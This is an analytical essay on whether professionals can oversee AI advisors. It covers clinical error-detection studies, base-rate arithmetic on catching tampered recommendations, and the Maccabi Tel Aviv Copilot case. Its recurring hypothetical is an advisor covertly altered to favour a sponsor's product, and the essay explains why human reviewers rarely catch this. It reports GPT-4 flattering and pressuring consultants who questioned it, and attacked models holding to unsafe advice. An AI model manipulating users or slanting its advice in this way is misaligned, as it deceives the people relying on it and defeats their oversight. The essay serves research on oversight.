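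Rejecting advice carries a risk too. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, they judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. The participants read short descriptions rather than sitting through a trial, and nobody had tampered with the AI in the story. Still, a doctor who departed from standard advice because they suspected it was slanted would have a hard time explaining this to a jury.

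### Military and intelligence users

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. A police counterterrorism unit might reasonably be unsure which rules apply to its AI advisor.

The 2023 version of the U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule applies to weapons, but an AI advisor that summarizes reports or drafts options for a staff officer can influence the same decision without being part of a weapon. The directive also doesn't help a commander whose judgment rests on slanted advice.

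Intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of analytic standards from 2015. It requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. An analyst who follows it should catch a report the advisor invented. But if the advisor cites only real reports and regularly leaves out those that support one explanation, every citation would pass a check, and the analyst would have to search the original reports to find what was missing.

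### How long checking takes

Suppose a doctor receives 20 recommendations a day and spends five minutes checking each one. The checking takes 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Article 26 entitles overseers to "the necessary support", which here would have to include that time.

Total checking time rises in proportion to the number of recommendations and the minutes spent on each. Checking 20 recommendations would take 40 minutes at two minutes each and 200 minutes at ten. A doctor with 50 recommendations a day would need more than four hours at five minutes each. Five minutes is probably enough to look up a dose or a guideline, but not to read the trials behind the guideline. It may also be more time than the advisor saved, in which case a hospital that bought the advisor for efficiency would be better off without it.

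The doctor could check only two of the 20 recommendations, chosen at random, which would take ten minutes. But then nine out of ten corrupted recommendations would go unchecked.

### How many alarms are real

Now suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is corrupted. This base rate is invented, since nobody knows the true one. The reviewer catches 70% of corrupted items and wrongly questions 5% of sound ones. In 100,000 recommendations:

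1. 100 are corrupted and 99,900 are sound.
2. The reviewer catches 70 of the 100 and misses 30.
3. The reviewer wrongly questions 5% of 99,900, which is 4,995.
4. That makes 5,065 alarms, of which 70 are real. This is about 1.4%, or 1 in 72.

In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The next table changes one number at a time.

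| For 100,000 recommendations | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| **Reviewer catches every corrupted item** | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| **False alarm rate of 1%** | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| **False alarm rate of 0.1%** | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| **1 item in 100 is corrupted** | 700 | 4,950 | 12.4% |
| **1 item in 10,000 is corrupted** | 7 | 5,000 | 0.14% |

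Even a perfect detection rate hardly helps, because nearly all the alarms are about sound advice. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but it usually means missing more corrupted items. Catching 70% with 5% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2, twice that of the two doctors in the earlier example. If the same reviewer objected less readily, so that false alarms fell to 0.1%, the detection rate would fall to about 18%. About 1 alarm in 7 would then be real, but 82 of the 100 corrupted items would get through.

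A doctor who receives 20 recommendations a day over 220 working days would receive 4,400 a year. About four would be corrupted, and the doctor would catch three. The doctor would also raise a false alarm roughly once every working day. At five minutes per check, catching each corrupted recommendation would take about 119 hours of checking, plus the time spent following up alarms. I expect most people would become less willing to object long before the first year ended.

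Checking is still worthwhile because ordinary mistakes are more common than corruption. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 recommendations contain an ordinary mistake and the reviewer catches 70% of those too. About 43% of the reviewer's alarms would then be correct. But the reviewer would catch 50 ordinary mistakes for every corrupted recommendation, and would have good reason to treat the corrupted one as another mistake. They would correct it, and the tampering would continue.

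The calculation also assumes corruption is spread evenly across topics, but an attacker would probably target one. If one in ten answers on that topic were corrupted, 61% of the reviewer's alarms about it would be real, so the reviewer has a strong reason to pay attention when several alarms concern the same topic. Looking for such clusters helps only if the reviewer can tell corrupted answers from sound ones, and the doctors in the invented hospital cannot.

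### Who should take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who answer for a system they barely control to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but these operators protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

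In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

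Elish and Green's argument applies more strongly to tampered language models, which they were not writing about. The Three Mile Island operators had other instrument readings that contradicted the light, but a doctor reading a suitable recommendation for product B may have no conflicting information.

The usual reply is that only the professional knows the patient or the situation. The FDA expects clinicians to combine a recommendation with "other information and factors of which the [health care professional] is aware." A doctor may know that a patient forgets evening pills, or that yesterday's kidney result has not reached the record. An officer may know that the bridge on the recommended route is closed. A vendor can't supply this knowledge, and a rule that excused professionals from using it would be dangerous. Responsibility may also keep people attentive, since *Automation Bias in the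 AI Act* lists accountability for outcomes among the factors psychologists link to automation bias.

Because doctors know the patient better, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for whether a recommendation suits that patient. But this knowledge does not reveal whether the advisor favors product B across thousands of patients, so it is a poor reason to hold them responsible for that too. The vendor knows what is in the system prompt and who has paid for it. The hospital can require the vendor to disclose both, and it can compare the advisor's answers across all its doctors.

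## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI advice?

The reviewer in the calculations above caught 70% of corrupted recommendations and wrongly questioned 5% of sound ones, but both figures were hypothetical. Researchers have tested real clinicians with seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately added to the advice. Detection rates ranged from about a third to more than four fifths, depending on the kind of error and what other information the clinicians had.

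Nearly all of these experiments tested plain errors, not advice deliberately tilted toward a product or sponsor. Clinicians would presumably catch corrupted advice less often than plain errors if it stayed within good practice, so these results are closer to an upper limit on how often they would catch it than to an estimate.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers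 had inserted errors in three of the six cases' recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out a marking scheme that gives points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. The group given sound advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group given advice with errors. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

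These averages understate the damage from each error because they cover all six cases, and everyone had sound advice for three of them. If the errors made no difference in those three, the whole loss came from the other three, where the score for the top diagnosis would have been about 62% (90.5 minus twice 14.4). On that assumption, the physicians lost nearly a third of the credit they would have earned in those cases without the errors.

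Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that the trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias. Demonstrating automation bias would require showing that physicians better resist the same wrong diagnosis when it comes from another source, such as a colleague's note, and the trial did not test this. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the physicians who received it.

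A hospital looking for a remedy needs to know whether physicians trust machines too much or would believe the same wrong information from a colleague, even though the harm to the patient is the same. Teaching physicians about machines ought to help with the first problem, but for the second they need better information to set against the wrong advice. The trial can't show what the 20 hours of training achieved, because everyone had it, but physicians still made plenty of errors afterward. In a later trial by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw accuracy ratings beside the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

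### Extreme doses in intensive care

Physicians did much better when the advice was extreme and they had already chosen a treatment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive care doctors six simulated sepsis cases in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed the patient and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended.

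The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, in the style of a dosing system rather than a chatbot. The doses were safe for four patients but far too high or too low for the other two, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 2.2 for the hypothetical reviewer. At these rates, if 1 in 1,000 recommendations were corrupted, only about 1 in 350 of those the doctors stopped would be corrupted.

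In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare 92% with 29%, which is too flattering to the doctors. The 92% includes cases where doctors didn't stop the unsafe recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes such requests, which doctors made after 36% of the safe recommendations. But stopping a safe recommendation wasn't always a mistake. The doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so some probably sincerely disagreed with a dose that the researchers considered safe.

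Rejecting a recommendation also didn't mean that the doctor was free of its influence. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A doctor who planned to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 200 would score 0.25, having moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice than after safe, but vasopressor doses moved more. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which in a real hospital might have undone that influence. Still, a doctor can reject a recommendation as dangerous and then prescribe a dose closer to it than they had planned.

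Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back more often to the chart, the monitor or the patient. It seems they recognized a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, and saw no need to investigate further.

The nurse made three scripted attempts to change each doctor's decision about one of the unsafe recommendations. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the recommendation.

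This is the best evidence that clinicians can act as a safeguard, but the study's conditions made bad advice easier to catch. The doctors had no other patients waiting, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. The errors were also deliberately obvious. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses may have inflated the detection rate. A recommendation of 20% too much vasopressor would have been well within the range these doctors prescribed on their own.

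### Drafts with something missing

An error can be very dangerous without looking extreme. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from patients, each with a reply that an AI had drafted. The physicians could edit a draft, replace it or send it as it was. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

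- The name of a medication contained a typo.
- The guidance on Covid-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The draft did not recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft treated the illness as a stomach bug.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PcMED Project, reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. One physician corrected all four.

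Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft and left the error in, perhaps to soften a phrase or add a greeting. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

The study can't show whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because it had only one example of each error and 20 participants. There is good reason to expect that they are. A reply about stomach viruses is sensible advice for most children who are vomiting, so nothing in the draft looks wrong. To catch the error, the physician has to go back to the parent's message and work out a diagnosis without relying on the draft. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it. But the typo and the old vaccine guidance, which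 were visible in the drafts, also got past at least 13 physicians.

The results suggest that an error's danger to the patient doesn't make it more noticeable. The physicians caught a potentially fatal mistake about a child no more often than a misspelled drug name. The unsafe doses in the intensive care study were also far from what the doctor had just prescribed, which may have mattered more than the danger.

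All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the child's condition when writing their own reply. The messages were also simulated, so the physicians had no real patient to worry about. But physicians could easily miss more errors under real conditions. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were fine, and an advisor in daily use would probably make serious errors less often than four times in 18. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

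### Does experience protect?

In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience reduced the damage from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. This is much closer to the beginners' result than to the veterans', so moderate experience gave little protection.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a language model. Residents, doctors still training in their specialty, assessed breast imaging cases using cancer risk estimates from ChatGPT. In half of the 300 assessments, the estimate was deliberately wrong, for instance giving an intermediate risk for a benign finding. The residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments with sound estimates and 67.3% of those with wrong ones. Early-stage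 residents' diagnoses were much less accurate when the estimate was wrong, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin disease from 12 photographs each, with and without an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong about two or three of the 12. Some physicians saw only its suggestion, and others also saw similar images, a heat map or an explanation from a language model. Wrong suggestions made no significant difference to the physicians' accuracy, whatever came with them. Members of the public had the easier task of telling melanomas from harmless moles, and their accuracy fell by 21 points when a language model explained a wrong suggestion.

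Lead author Orson Xu gives a plausible reason in his interview with Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas someone without training may use the explanation to form an opinion.

However, the physicians' first diagnosis without the AI was right for only 11.5% of the photographs, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen even if they had followed every wrong suggestion. The fact that the study found no drop is therefore weak evidence that they resisted wrong advice.

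Because the two tasks differed in difficulty, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only for images the AI also got right. This measure can also mislead, because a physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right would count as deferential about three times in four. Part of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect how much they knew about skin disease.

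Whether physicians saw the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own diagnosis is a fairer test, because the researchers assigned the order at random. More physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who got explanations from a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the limit of the protection clinical training gives. The finding fits with the intensive care study, where every doctor prescribed before seeing the AI's doses. But Xu and colleagues spread 153 physicians over eight conditions, so 19 points is only about four people, and the physicians' final accuracy did not depend on the order.

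A randomized trial of an image model for lung pathology offers better evidence of resistance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. This 2.3% error rate is far more realistic than the half or third in some other experiments. Even with errors this rare, only 12 readings, a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The readers didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because this kind of measure doesn't count a reader as harmed if they would have made the same mistake alone.

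### Explanations and citations

Vendors often offer explanations of the AI's recommendations as the solution to wrong advice, and American regulators expect clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues published an early test of this idea in JAMA in 2023. It is one of the few experiments in which the AI's errors were systematic, which makes it more relevant to corrupted advice than experiments with random errors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians who worked through written cases with systematically biased recommendations became less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

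An explanation can help only if the clinician studies it and recognizes the faulty reasoning. The intensive care doctors didn't spend more time on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a fair number of them contained errors.

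Citations might make AI advice safer, because a clinician can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes, not errors planted for the study.

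CORA raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA then offered a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to.

The numbers are small, and the physicians decided what counted as support. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but physicians who were already changing their minds may have been more willing to count a source as support. So the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

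It was reasonable for the physicians to trust a supporting source. CORA was right about 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the others. Checking citations therefore helps catch ordinary errors. It protects less against tampering, because a deliberately biased advisor can cite a sound trial for every recommendation, and a doctor who checks the trial will trust the advisor more.

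### When patients' results contradict the AI

Doctors can also check AI advice against what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would use these outcomes to correct a misleading AI. In two online experiments, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labeled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

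The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

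| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: share given the drug** | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| **Experiment 1: rated effectiveness** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2: share given the drug** | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| **Experiment 2: rated effectiveness** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

On average, the physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that a useless drug worked.

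The main reason seems to be that following the label determines which evidence the physician collects. At the average rates in the second experiment, a physician would give the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 16 would recover, and to about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients, of whom 8 would recover. The first group has twice as many successes, although the recovery rate is 70% in both. The physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug is useless, but following the label leaves only about seven untreated patients in the first group.

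The AI's error is harder to notice when the drug works, because acting on its label produces results that appear to confirm it. At the average rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others, because the physician gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right, while patients in the other group went without an effective treatment.

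The ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were 69.5 and 67.6, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often patients got better after taking the drug, without subtracting those who would have got better anyway. This can't explain the lower ratings for the other group. In that group, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective, which fits the idea that their choices shaped their beliefs, but Vinas and colleagues note that their design can't prove this.

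In the first experiment, physicians who considered the system reliable or liked AI in general did not follow the labels significantly more than the others. An earlier version of the experiment, with ordinary internet users and no mention of AI, had produced the same pattern. This supports the objection that Zwaan and colleagues raised about the diagnosis trial, because misleading labels seem to sway people even without special trust in machines.

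The setting was very artificial. The physicians knew only the label for each patient, with no medical history, test results or experience of the disease to compare it with, and they had only two options. The researchers recruited them through an online platform and relied on their word that they were doctors. Nobody told them that the AI might be experimental, so they may reasonably have assumed that somebody had validated it. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real clinics.

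The experiment's task was also easier than real practice in other ways. Every patient had the same disease, each result arrived immediately, and giving or withholding the drug carried no risk. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner may wait months to learn whether the patient has a stroke or a bleed, and may never hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital. Doctors also can't withhold a promising drug to see what happens, and because they see few patients of each kind, chance can hide even a large difference.

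### What the caught errors have in common

No experiment has varied the size of an error while keeping everything else the same, so the detection rates can't be compared directly. The intensive care doctors were shown extreme doses, but they also had plenty of time, had already recorded a decision and had been warned that the AI was unproven. Any of these might explain why they did so much better than the physicians who approved drafts.

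When clinicians catch wrong advice, the common factor is probably that they had a definite expectation and the advice clearly contradicted it. An extreme dose, for example, contradicts the expectation of any doctor who has just chosen a moderate one. Experience helps because it gives clinicians more expectations and more confidence in them. An omission is probably harder to catch because it contradicts nothing unless the clinician has independently thought of the missing point. Contrary evidence helps when the clinician already has it, as the dermatologists did when they had answered the question and found no support in the sources. It helps much less when the clinician has to collect it while following the advice.

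By this standard, the biased advisor in the invented hospital is close to a worst case, because a recommendation for product B never surprises an experienced doctor.

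## How do analysts, police and military officers fare?

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave officials in Birmingham a report that cited a football match invented by Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. The force wanted to keep supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa, and its report said that the club had last played in Britain in November 2023, against West Ham. This was an ordinary error, and nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with Copilot. A quick look at West Ham's results could have exposed it, but no one caught it before the report reached the officials.

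Researchers have run far fewer experiments on police officers, analysts and soldiers than on doctors, and those few also mostly test plain errors. A well-documented real case is therefore unusually valuable.

### The match against West Ham

The fullest account of how the error got through is a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. The letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. On October 16, a safety advisory group, which brings together the council, the police and others to advise on public events, decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, it arranged to meet again on October 24, and its chair asked the police for a written report setting out their evidence. The chair said the group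 would use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The invented match appeared in that report, written after the first decision, so it can't have persuaded the group the first time, but it was part of the case for keeping the ban.

The error began when an officer searched the system that football police use across the country for Maccabi's last visit and found nothing. The officer then searched the web, Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs in a hearing on January 6, 2026, transcribed by UK Parliament. An MP reasonably asked why the officer hadn't stopped after the first search. The national lead for football policing confirmed that Maccabi had played in Britain and that the system held no record of any incident. The empty result from this reliable source in effect meant that there had been no trouble worth recording, but the officer treated it as missing information.

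An assistant chief constable told the same hearing that the search result went to the operation's first planning meeting, when the force still expected to host the fans. The search result had therefore probably been circulating for weeks by October 24. The commander responsible for the match plan wrote the report, and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. The force's intelligence unit could have validated the material, but some of it never went through the unit, and the intelligence commander for the match had no part in preparing the report.

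The advisory group didn't catch the error either. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who investigated the affair, criticizes the group for not challenging the police evidence, but accepts that its members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organization. Many people can read a report without checking it if each assumes that the previous reader did.

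In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog, announced that it was investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating a senior officer who allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate. It has not yet decided whether either has a case to answer.

The police did not find the errors themselves. Someone leaked the report, and on November 23 The Sunday Times wrote that the Dutch police didn't recognize parts of the report's account of an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. When MPs asked about the West Ham match on December 1, Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On January 6 he blamed a Google search and said, "We do not use AI." But a member of the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination",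 meaning something the model had made up. Guildford then corrected his evidence. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said he had only recently learned of Copilot's role, while preparing material for the inspection.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. The use of Copilot was unauthorized, and staff had not at first told him about it. But others in the force knew by January 6, and the MPs thought he should have found out before testifying a second time. A force that doesn't know it has used an AI advisor can't check what else the advisor contributed.

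In its final report, the inspectorate tells chief constables to put robust quality checks on intelligence produced with AI, and wants members of advisory groups to declare when they have used it, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Declaring AI use is probably more useful than adding checks, since West Midlands Police already had people who could check intelligence but didn't send all of it to them.

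### Errors that lean one way

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. The inspectorate defines confirmation bias as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*).

Besides the invented match, Cooke's letter lists seven inaccurate statements the report made about the Amsterdam match in November 2024. The report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report said the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. It also mentioned serious assaults on taxi drivers, but the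 official record had only one report of an assault, on one driver.

All seven errors made the disorder look worse or the fans look more dangerous. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going this way would be 1 in 128. This is only a rough guide, because one exaggeration tends to lead to another and Cooke listed only some of the errors. But the example shows how comparing errors side by side can reveal a bias.

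The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. A police letter of October 10, six days before the group's decision, already contained some material from an AI search. These claims probably did more damage than the West Ham match, because the police's view of what happened in Amsterdam was the main reason they turned against hosting the fans. They were also harder to catch than an invented match, because exaggerations are partly true.

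Even so, the police had enough information to catch several of these errors. They had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which confirmed that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Contrary evidence helped people who already had it in the experiments with clinicians, but it made no difference in Birmingham, presumably because nobody compared the reports with the draft.

None of this shows that Copilot was biased against Maccabi. Suppose an unbiased advisor makes 20 errors about a threat, ten overstating it and ten understating it. An officer who expects trouble finds the understatements odd and corrects eight of them, but corrects only two of the overstatements. The finished report then contains eight overstatements and two understatements. The officer's selective checking caused this imbalance, but someone who reads only the finished report can't tell it apart from the work of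 a tampered advisor.

Research on public officials describes a related tendency called selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it by asking people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of performance predictions. Participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

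Those participants were members of the public, and the pattern did not reappear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants. They ran the repeat soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful. The study, which used predictions nobody had tampered with, is therefore decent evidence that people are inclined to do this but weak evidence that officials usually do.

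Still, selective adherence would make some corrupted advice much harder to catch. An attacker who knows what a police unit already believes can make its advisor exaggerate that belief slightly, and the officers will have little reason to check. The same could happen without an attacker if the advisor drifts toward agreeing with its users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025. Officers would check corrupted advice much more closely if it contradicted their beliefs, so selective adherence also offers some protection against an attacker who wants to change their minds.

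### Consultants who questioned the model

A professional who becomes suspicious may ask the advisor to justify its advice. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study of business consultants who tried this. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues tracked 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the tactics in the model's replies whenever a consultant questioned its suggestions.

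GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. It first produced more statistics and other material to support its original answer. If the consultant kept questioning it, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questioning produced a wider mix of arguments, including claims about the model's own credibility. GPT-4 also presented its errors as minor or blamed the consultant for not providing data.

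The study is good evidence of how the model behaved, but much weaker evidence of how the consultants responded. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that users are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong answer. Consultants may also have pressed hardest where they disagreed most, which would make long arguments more common in those conversations with any model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody had instructed it to promote a particular brand.

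The study does reveal a problem with asking an advisor to check itself. The model's reply is useful only if it differs depending on whether the first answer was right. A model that defends every answer, or flatters its users by abandoning every answer they object to, doesn't help the consultant tell right answers from wrong ones. A corrupted advisor could be worse than either, since whoever planted its instructions could also tell it how to respond to doubts. In Lee and colleagues' simulated patient conversations, the attacked models usually stuck to their unsafe recommendation even after a question about safety.

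The consultants at least had the company's data and could work out the answer separately. For this reason, Kellogg's team recommends checking facts outside the chat. An intelligence analyst whose advisor has summarized 3,000 reports has no quick way to do the same.

### Experience and military training

In the main experiments on national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This shows who gives up a correct answer because of wrong advice, and who makes the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting an algorithm's advice although it is likely to be right.

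People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could do harm by making wary staff overconfident. However, the survey compared people who already differed in experience, so it can't show what a course would do.

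Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the advisor as highly competent. The second factor makes tampering harder to notice, because an advisor that performed well in tests last year will keep its reputation after someone alters it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave Horowitz and Kahn's experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely. This suggests that military personnel do the task differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had used members of the public partly because they saw no reason to expect such a difference.

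Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. Timing could also explain part of the difference, because the cadets took the survey in May 2025, about two years after the public did, and by then many more people had learned from experience that chatbots make things up. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did spent about 12 minutes on a task with no real consequences.

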